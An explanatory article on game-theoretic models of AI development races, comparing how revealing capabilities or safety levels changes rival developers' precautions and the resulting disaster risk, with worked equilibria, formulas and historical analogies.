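# Safety transparency and capability transparency in AI race models

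## What rivals in an AI race can observe about each other

In an AI race, several companies or states each try to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Researchers model these races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In most of these models, the developers, or teams, differ in strength and choose how careful to be. A less careful team builds its AI sooner, but if it wins, that AI is more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

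The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published as a journal article in 2016. The paper finds that disaster becomes more likely when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are. Its model has no scenario in which teams observe how much care their rivals are taking, so it doesn't show whether that information would make the race safer.

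### Safety against performance

Careful development takes money and time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write that it can require data curation, system testing, research into social effects and, in some cases, technical work to make a system reliably safe. A company could use the same resources to build a less constrained system sooner. It therefore gives up the most by being careful when being first is most valuable, for example when the first company to market can patent its innovations or buy up scarce hardware and talent before its rivals. Some precautions also make the product worse, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car.

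In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) gives two fairly extreme hypothetical cases in which safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. In one, the work needed to control an advanced AI takes another six months after the rest of the system is fully functional. In the other, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept either handicap and stay ahead, but in a close race it might lose the lead to a less careful rival.

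*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the Manhattan Project as an illustration. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for further calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that this was improbable, though Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the Trinity test. The paper attributes the preference for speed partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress.

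The trade-off may not hold in every case. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its market, and that these advantages may often outweigh those of being first. They also note that AI development may have no finish line. Race models assume a substantial prize for finishing first, and their conclusions about safety depend on that assumption.

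### Equilibrium in a small example

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to complete a long safety test or skip it. The table gives their payoffs, with Lab A's first. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which uses them for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave both players worse off.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
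|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A skips | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 2 by skipping and 0 by testing. Lab A therefore skips in either case. Lab B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. Mutual skipping is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual testing is not an equilibrium, because either lab could move from 3 to 4 by skipping its test.

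An equilibrium is a prediction of where self-interested choices settle, and it may be bad for everyone involved. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusual game because one action is best whatever the other player does. In the race model, a team's best safety level depends on what its rivals choose, so information about them can change its decision.

### The payoffs of the basic model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, its strength in the race before it decides how much to spend on safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, who reuse the model to study a profit-sharing pledge, describe capability as the speed at which a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. The model draws each team's capability independently and uniformly from the interval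 between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and the two numbers give its score:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability *s*, its own safety level, the project succeeds; with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, i.e., how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team. Writing *s*<sub>w</sub> for the winner's safety level, the expected payoffs are:

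winner: *s*<sub>w</sub>  
each loser: (1 − *e*) × *s*<sub>w</sub>

The parameter *e* measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory, from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues give the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Such a team would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster (*s* = 0.6) to win if the alternative were certain defeat by a perfectly safe rival (*s* = 1), because at 40% the two options have the same expected payoff, 0.6.

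Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up the slogan from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who have the milder worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In the model, an enmity only slightly above 0.1 would be enough for a team to accept a 10% risk.

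In an example with two teams, Team A has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.5, for a score of 0.4. Team B has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.4, for a score of 0.2. Team A wins and has an even chance of success. With enmity at 0.4, A's expected payoff is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. B could overtake A only by cutting its safety below 0.2, which would reduce its expected payoff to less than 0.2, so it does better to lose. With enmity at 1, losing is worth nothing to B, so it does better to cut its safety and win. At either enmity, A could do better by raising its safety to just under 0.7, since it would still win. These choices are therefore not a Nash equilibrium in either case.

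Cutting safety helps a team more when the capability range µ is small. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is a tenth of the range over which capabilities vary, but if µ is 0.5, it outweighs any possible gap in capability. The quantity of interest throughout is the disaster risk, which is 1 − *s*<sub>w</sub> averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn.

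Emery-Xu and colleagues keep these payoffs for a race between two states but add luck, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. They use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly the score affects the probability of winning. The original model is the limiting case in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

### Capability transparency and safety transparency

Capability transparency means that teams can see each other's capability before they choose how safe to be. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same three, and suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may have wanted to show their capability through the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. In both papers, "public information" refers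 only to capability, and teams still choose their safety levels without seeing anyone else's.

Safety transparency means that a team can see a rival's safety level *s*, the precaution actually taken, before making its own choice or its next one. Seeing only the rival's score would not be enough, because a score of 0.4 could belong to a strong team that takes many precautions or to a weaker one that takes few. An impressive product on the market is arguably closer to a score than to a measure of capability or safety alone.

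Capability and safety affect a team's score equally but in opposite directions. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that "Nature endows" each state with its capability, which they trace to existing attributes such as GDP and military expenditure, while each state chooses its safety investment. This is a simplification, because over several years capability is also partly a choice, as a lab can hire people and buy chips. In the basic model, a team cannot change its capability, whether or not rivals observe it, but it can choose a different safety level if it expects rivals to see it. Safety transparency can therefore change the behaviour of both the observing team, which responds to what it sees, and the observed team, which anticipates being seen.

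Sharing safety research is different from revealing safety levels. A lab that publishes a method for controlling AI systems may make precautions less burdensome for every lab, which in the model would mean that a given *s* takes less off the score. Merely letting rivals see how much testing a lab does has no such effect. In his paper on openness, Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness, and finds openness about capabilities mixed. His judgment about safety techniques cannot be extended to the visibility of safety levels.

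Safety transparency between rivals also differs from showing safety to customers or regulators. Askell and colleagues note that customers who know how safe a product is can refuse to buy an unsafe one or pay less for it, and that unsafe releases can bring lawsuits, burdensome regulation and a loss of reputation. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI, partly because customers can judge the safety of a complex model no better than that of aviation software. Where the pressures work, they change what a company earns from being careful, even if it has no competitors. The basic race model contains no customers or regulators, and rivals can react only through their own choice of safety. A published safety report may reach rivals, customers and regulators at once, so any benefit that follows it could come through more than one of these groups.

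### Seeing a choice in time

According to the encyclopedia, a game is simultaneous if players choose without knowing each other's choices, even if they choose at different times. For example, two businesses may commit to their marketing campaigns months apart, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows what the other has decided or will decide.

In the basic race, every team chooses its safety level once, without knowing the others' choices. Suppose an inspector publishes all the levels the next day. The information comes too late to affect any team's choice, and payoffs are also unchanged as long as customers and courts do not react to the published levels. Every equilibrium of the race without publication is therefore also an equilibrium with it, and the disaster risk stays the same.

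Disclosure matters only if someone still has a decision to make. One team may fix its safety level and let the other see it before choosing. Game theorists call the team that chooses first the first mover, whether or not it is first to market. The teams may also choose repeatedly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, taken from Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing each other's choice, which they learn in time for the next round, if there is one. The race lasts at least five rounds and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. All of this assumes that the disclosed safety level is the true one and that the team cannot secretly lower it afterwards, which binding commitments are meant to prevent.

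Even timely information may leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose Lab A in the small example decides first and Lab B sees its choice. If A tests, B gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing, so B skips. Lab A foresees this and skips too, and both labs again get 2. According to the encyclopedia, other games often do have different outcomes when players move in sequence rather than simultaneously. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, and a visible commitment can decide the result. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, imagines a player who persuades the other driver to give way by putting on a blindfold.

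### Whether visible safety reverses the effect

Armstrong and colleagues call their finding about capabilities an information hazard, a term from the same paper. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Spreading the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example. The hazard in the race model is less familiar, because the teams learn only where they stand in the race, not how to build an AI, and this knowledge changes their choices.

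Although information about endowments can do harm in this way, information about choices may help. A team may cut corners because it fears that a rival is doing so, and seeing that the rival is careful would remove that fear. A team also has less to gain from cutting corners if it knows that others will see and may respond in kind. Askell and colleagues, who treat responsible development as a collective action problem, list high trust between developers among the conditions that make cooperation more likely, and trust is easier to maintain when each side can check on the other. This argument assumes that developers respond to their rivals' conduct, but they might respond mainly to the size of the risk or to their own willingness to take it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) aims to separate these motives in human players.

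The reason for doubt is that a rival can exploit visible caution. In the earlier example, if Team B knows A's capability and sees A's safety level of 0.5, it can work out that it will win by setting its own just below 0.2. Rivals would also see recklessness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, describes how one company's decision to reduce safety testing puts pressure on the others to match it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium in a similar way, with each team repeatedly reducing its safety a little in response to the others' reductions. Their formal model leaves this process out, and it could only happen if teams had some view of each other's precautions.

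## Why revealing capabilities raises risk in the original model

Cutting safety raises a team's score, which may turn a defeat into a victory. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level at which the possible gain balances the added danger. That level depends on what the teams know about capabilities, because they use that knowledge to judge how likely a small cut is to change the winner.

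The two teams from the earlier example, A with capability 0.9 and B with 0.6, illustrate each scenario. The capability range µ is 1, and enmity is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### When no team knows any capability

In this scenario the teams do not even know their own capability. They all have the same information, so the paper solves for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s*. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*.

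Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε, and the figure is the same for any number of teams. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is ε × *es*/µ. The expected cost is ε/*n*, because with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its project is now less likely to succeed by ε. Gain and cost are equal when

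*s* = µ/(*en*)

This formula applies as long as µ is below *en*. Once µ reaches *en*, every team takes full precautions, a safety level of 1. In the example, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Because they take equal precautions, their order doesn't change, and A wins by 0.4 to 0.1.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability *x* can choose its safety level based on *x*, so an equilibrium is now a rule *s*(*x*) that gives a safety level for every capability a team might have. Bova and colleagues note that this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players who hold private information.

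Armstrong and colleagues assume that a stronger team always ends up with a higher score. Otherwise, they argue, it would do better to destroy part of its capability. A team with capability *x* therefore wins if all its *n* − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If the team cuts its safety by ε, its score matches that of a team whose capability is higher by ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost, as before, gives

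*es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′)

and a straight line solves this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

The safety level reaches 1 at *x* = *en* − *e* + 1, and teams stronger than that take full precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so A chooses 0.45 and B chooses 0.3.

Both teams are less careful than when they didn't know their capabilities and chose 0.5. Learning its own capability never makes a team more careful. Even the strongest possible team, with *x* = µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is never more than the µ/(*en*) it would choose without that knowledge.

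Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of ignorant teams. When two teams are ignorant, each has an even chance of being behind, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or harm it, and it knows that its rival has the same problem. The spread of the scores also matters. Ignorant teams all subtract the same amount from their capabilities, so their scores are as far apart as their capabilities. When teams know their own strength, the stronger ones give up more of it for safety, which brings the scores closer together. In the example, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. A team can then overtake more of the rivals it might be facing with a small cut in safety, so cutting is more tempting for everyone.

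### When every team knows every capability

With public capabilities, the outcome depends only on the two strongest teams. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and suppose that the leader chooses safety *s*<sub>top</sub>. The second team can draw level only by setting its own safety at *s*<sub>top</sub> − Δ. If it goes just below that level and wins, it gets almost *s*<sub>top</sub> − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*<sub>top</sub>. It prefers defeat as long as

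(1 − *e*)*s*<sub>top</sub> ≥ *s*<sub>top</sub> − Δ, or *s*<sub>top</sub> ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of exactly Δ/*e*. If its lead, Δ, is at least *e*, it can take full precautions. Weaker teams do not constrain the leader further, since they would have to give up even more safety to catch up.

In the example, A leads by 0.3, so at enmity 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.3, compared with 0.45 when capabilities were private and 0.5 when nobody knew anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the second team's equilibrium safety level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which is zero for B. Both teams then score 0.6, and the equilibrium holds only if the stronger team wins the tie. B's recklessness never causes a disaster because B loses, but it keeps A from being more careful, since any extra precaution would let B win.

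If enmity is only 0.4, A can choose a safety level of 0.75. B could catch up by choosing a safety level of 0.45, but winning at that level would give it an expected payoff of 0.45, the same as losing to A (0.6 × 0.75), so B has no reason to overtake.

### The disaster risk in each scenario

In all three scenarios the strongest team wins. The strongest of *n* teams has an average capability of *n*µ/(*n* + 1), and its average lead over the second is µ/(*n* + 1). As long as no team reaches full safety, putting these averages into the safety formulas gives the disaster risk. For wider capability ranges, the risk is an integral over the cases in which the winner still takes less than full precautions.

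| What teams know | Narrow capability range | Wide capability range |
|---|---|---|
| No capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |

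For two teams, the last entry simplifies to *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²). With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, ignorant teams choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so their risk is zero. With private capabilities the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3, and with public capabilities it is 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12. The next table gives more two-team cases.

| Enmity *e* | Range µ | No capability known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
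| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is the safest scenario in every row, and for any number of teams, any capability range and any enmity above zero, it is never less safe than either kind of knowledge. With public capabilities, the leader's average safety is at most µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), which is less than the µ/(*en*) that ignorant teams choose. With private capabilities, no team is more careful than an ignorant one, and nearly all are less careful unless the range is wide enough for full safety.

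Teams also do better on average when they know less about capabilities. Bova and colleagues point out that, averaged over capabilities, every team has the same chance of winning, so a team's expected payoff is proportional to the winner's expected safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, each team's expected payoff is 0.50 if neither knows any capabilities, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.29 if all capabilities are public. But a team that has already drawn a high capability may prefer capabilities to be public. With µ = 1 and enmity 1, a team at 0.9 facing a rival at 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if capabilities are private and 0.8 if they are public, so it would gain from having its lead known.

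### Weak winners and close seconds

The dangerous cases are different in the private and public scenarios. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks with safety. This can cause a disaster only if a weak team wins, which requires all the other teams to be weak too. As the range of capabilities widens, the probability that a given team falls below a fixed level of capability shrinks in proportion to 1/µ, so the probability that all *n* teams do shrinks in proportion to 1/µ<sup>*n*</sup>.

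With public capabilities, strong teams also gamble if a rival is close behind. This only requires two teams to have similar capabilities, and the probability of that falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues use this difference to explain why public information becomes the more dangerous kind when the capability range is wide.

In the row with µ = 10, the overall risk is about seven times as high with public capabilities as with private ones. With private capabilities, the winner takes less than full precautions only if both teams have a capability below 2, which happens 4% of the time, and the average risk in those cases is one third. With public capabilities, the leader takes less than full precautions whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens 19% of the time, and the average risk in those cases is about a half.

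Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Space Race to illustrate the effect of a close second. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The public launch of Sputnik changed American priorities. A first American attempt failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit in January 1958, four months after Sputnik. This fits the model, since a public demonstration revealed a close race and prompted a rush. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because the account documents a change in priorities and a failed test, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Space Race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

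### When public capabilities are safer than private ones

In the last row of the table, revealing capabilities lowers risk, contrary to the usual summary of the model. At *e* = 1/2 and µ = 1/2, the risk is 0.78 if each team knows only its own capability and 0.67 if all capabilities are public. The risk is lower in the public case because the stronger of the two teams chooses more safety on average. In the private case, its safety is its capability divided by 1.5. Its capability averages 1/3, so its safety averages 0.22. In the public case, its safety is its lead over the other team divided by 0.5. The lead averages only 1/6, but dividing by the smaller number gives an average safety of 0.33.

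Low enmity improves safety more when capabilities are public. A second team that does not much mind losing will let a fairly careful leader win, and the leader knows how careful it can be and still win. When capabilities are private, the leader has to allow for a close rival even if the rival is far behind. In the example with capabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity 0.4, A chooses a safety level of 0.64 when capabilities are private and 0.75 when they are public.

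Armstrong and colleagues write that public information can be safer when µ and enmity (*e*) are both low. Their formulas support the somewhat broader claim that public capabilities are safer than private ones whenever µ is no greater than *e*, for any *e* below 1 and any number of teams. The advantage is small when *e* is close to 1. When *e* equals 1, the two risks are equal up to µ = 1, and above that, public information is more dangerous.

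For two teams and a range of at least 1 + *e*, comparing the two formulas shows that public information is more dangerous when

µ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*)

The threshold is about µ = 1.67 at *e* = 1/2 and about µ = 2.47 at *e* = 0.2. Openness about capabilities is therefore the safer option over a wider range of µ when enmity is lower. If enmity is above roughly 0.62, the two risks become equal before µ reaches 1 + *e*, so the threshold must be calculated with the formula for narrower ranges. At *e* = 0.9, the threshold is about µ = 1.44.

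Emery-Xu and colleagues write this condition with (1 + *e*)³ instead of (1 + *e*)² in both the journal article and the preprint. The cube appears to be a mistake. It would put the threshold at µ = 3 when *e* = 1, but the public risk of 5/12 already exceeds the private risk of 1/3 at µ = 2. A graph in their preprint also shows that the two risks are equal at *e* = 0.9 and µ = 1.44 when the higher score always wins. This agrees with the original formulas, while the cubed condition would require µ to be about 2.84.

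The abstract of the original report leaves out this exception and states that danger rises as teams learn more about their rivals' capabilities and their own. The 2016 journal version repeats the sentence and adds only that the results would have to persist in more realistic models. The body of the report recommends encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret when capability matters more or enmity is higher. It adds that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which teams may need to reach an agreement.

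### Enmity, range and the number of teams

In all three scenarios, a wider capability range always lowers the disaster risk or leaves it at zero, and teams in equilibrium take almost no precautions as µ approaches zero. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ because it depends largely on the technology, though research funders could favour approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

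Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With two teams and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 1/2 cuts the risk from 0.50 to zero if nobody knows any capability, from 0.67 to 0.56 if each team knows its own, and from 0.67 to 0.42 if all capabilities are public. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Closer coordination might let teams agree to leave the Nash equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

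Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. It also does so when capabilities are unknown, unless their range is wide enough for full safety. At *e* = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.67 with public capabilities and from zero to 0.60 with unknown ones. With more teams, the average gap between the top two is smaller, so the leader has less room to be cautious when capabilities are public.

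With private capabilities, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. A team of a given strength chooses a lower safety level when it has more rivals, because *n* appears in the denominator of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). But the best of five teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and stronger teams are more careful. The first effect is larger when the range of capabilities is narrow. At *e* = 1/2 and µ = 1, the risk rises from 0.56 with two teams to 0.72 with five. At µ = 6, it falls from 0.021 to 0.005 with private capabilities but rises from 0.08 to 0.19 with public ones.

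Using a more recent model, Gan (2026) also finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that individual teams respond to competition in this way. The labs in the model compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's overall hazard at a given common research effort does not depend on the number of labs. This result is about each lab's behaviour, and the private scenario shows that the overall risk need not move in the same direction.

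Armstrong and colleagues favour a policy of encouraging teams to merge. Splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

### Whether a team can be ignorant of its own capability

The general part of the result, that ignorance is never worse, assumes a rather strange kind of ignorance, since companies usually have some idea of how good they are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption may seem unusual, and defend it with the state of AI research at the time. They argue that people and organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which routes were most likely to lead there, and so were in effect ignorant of their own ability to build it.

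The defence is stronger for uncertainty about routes than for uncertainty about difficulty. In the model, capability matters only relative to the capabilities of others, and the teams' capabilities are independent of each other. If AI turns out to be twice as hard as everyone thought, all teams are further from the goal, but a team that knew it was ahead still knows it. Uncertainty about routes creates the kind of ignorance that the model requires. When one lab bets on one method and its rival on another, neither can tell from its staff and budget where it stands in the race until it becomes clear which method works.

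That kind of uncertainty shrinks as a field converges on similar methods and as companies release products, since each company can then run its rivals' systems on the same tests as its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the scenario without information as a lower bound on what states know, because a state probably has at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. They consider private information more realistic, since states in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, operated in closed cities that most maps omitted and even Soviet citizens could not enter.

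AI companies fall between the private and public scenarios. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI development as creating a shared risk of disaster and assumes that others can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. This assumption reflects the gap between the systems that firms have released and the often more secret ones they use internally. Each firm therefore knows its own capabilities but has outdated information about its competitors'.

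Such companies already know how well their own systems perform, so the case of complete ignorance no longer applies to them. A disclosure rule can still change how much their rivals find out, and how soon. The relevant comparison is therefore between private and public capabilities, and in the original model neither is always safer. Making capabilities public raises the risk if enmity is high and the capability range is wide, and lowers it if enmity is below 1 and the range is narrow. These results hold only for races in which the higher score is certain to win.

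## When revealing capabilities lowers risk

In real research, the weaker team sometimes wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues include this kind of luck in their model, and many of the resulting races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

### How luck enters the race

The probability of winning now depends on the difference between the two scores:

chance that A wins = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

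Here "lead" is A's score minus B's, exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is zero, each team has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the original model.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two equal teams (*e* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
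| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

The last column applies to two teams that know they are equally capable. Suppose both choose a safety level *s*, and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. When the scores are level, this raises its chance of winning by ε*m*/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*mes*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*), and if that is more than 1, both teams take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.9, they do so once *m* falls to about 2.2, whereas two equal teams in the original model take no precautions.

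Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example of luck from nuclear research. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, but the Soviets, who were behind, had already discovered that graphite could do this and failed to apply it.

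### Far apart or close together

When teams learn each other's capabilities, the disaster risk falls if their capabilities are far apart, because the teams compete less, and rises if they are close, because the teams cut safety to get ahead. The table shows both effects for three pairs of teams, calculated from the model with public capabilities, *m* = 5 and an enmity of 1.

| Capabilities of A and B | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
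|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 62% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 76% | 0.30 |

The risk halves between the first row and the last, but only A becomes more careful. B takes fewer precautions the further behind it is, because it will probably lose the race anyway and so risks little by being reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that public knowledge stops weak laggards from skimping on safety, which is true in some races. At an enmity of 0.5 and *m* = 20, for example, a team whose capability is 0.8 below its rival's chooses a safety level of about 0.55, compared with 0.2 if the two were equal. When enmity is at its maximum, a wide gap lowers risk only because the leader is more careful.

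Some evidence from human players suggests that those who fall behind do not become more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This finding was exploratory and fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being further ahead made Unsafe less likely, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

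The Manhattan Project offers evidence both for and against the idea that knowing a rival's capabilities lowers risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But they also note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

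### Where the ranking changes

Whether public capabilities are safer overall depends on how often teams turn out to be close and how strongly they react. In the paper's main figure, where the capability range µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, private capabilities are riskier than public ones when *m* is below about 6 and less risky above that.

The information hazard can arise even when a slight lead does not guarantee a win. At a decisiveness of 6, luck still matters a lot between closely matched teams, and a team with a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time. But if one of two equally capable teams takes full precautions and the other takes none, the reckless team leads by 1 and wins 99.8% of the time.

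Public capabilities are riskier above *m* = 6, but the difference disappears again as the outcome approaches certainty, where both risks are about 0.495. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the public risk falls slightly once *m* is above 20. The risk also rises and then falls for the teams with capabilities 0.9 and 0.6. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, their disaster risk is 0.55 at *m* = 5, 0.76 at *m* = 20 and 0.70 when the higher score always wins. If there is no luck, A can stop cutting safety once B has no reason to overtake it. If luck plays even a small part, A can always improve its odds of winning by cutting further, and B sometimes wins with almost no precautions.

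An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states in its abstract that the original information hazard "only holds under high decisiveness". The hazard also requires a wide enough capability range.

### Why safety recovers faster when capabilities are public

As decisiveness (*m*) falls, teams become more careful with either public or private capabilities, but faster when they are public. This is because of how much a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning. When the scores are level, cutting safety by 0.01 adds about 5 percentage points at *m* = 20 and 2.5 at *m* = 10. When the scores are 0.15 apart, the same cut adds about 0.9 points at *m* = 20 and 1.5 at *m* = 10, because luck matters more at lower *m* and a team can catch a more distant rival.

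In a highly decisive race with public capabilities, the two scores are nearly equal, so the temptation to cut safety falls in proportion to *m* and safety rises quickly. A team that knows only its own capability has to consider both close and distant rivals. As *m* falls, cutting safety helps less against close rivals and more against distant ones. These effects partly cancel, so the team's safety level changes slowly at first.

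Emery-Xu and colleagues base their explanation on the same quantity, which is *m*/4 when the scores are equal. They call it the effect of decisiveness on the probability of winning, but it is the effect of a change in the score on that probability. With that correction, the argument supports their conclusion.

They also prove that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness. Luck adds to the uncertainty that already keeps ignorant teams careful. At the values in their figure, ignorant teams take full precautions until *m* reaches about 4.8. Their disaster risk is 0.05 at *m* = 6 and approaches 0.20 as the outcome becomes certain. The paper also reports that ignorance is safer than public capabilities over much of the parameter space, but the proof does not cover that comparison.

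### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model only the winner's precautions matter. This is unrealistic if a losing team also tests dangerous prototypes on the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average of both teams':

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

The weight γ runs from 1, which gives the original model, down to 0.5, where both teams' precautions count equally. In every information scenario, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows. This result is proved for ignorant teams, but for public capabilities it rests on numerical simulations at an enmity of 0.9.

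As long as the formula for ignorant teams gives a safety level below 1, sharing responsibility multiplies that level by 1 − *e*(1 − γ). With µ = 1.44, enmity *e* = 0.9 and *m* = 10, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the safety level from 0.89 to 0.49 and raises the risk from 0.11 to 0.51. This is a public good problem, because each precaution still reduces a team's performance by the same amount, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival whenever the rival wins.

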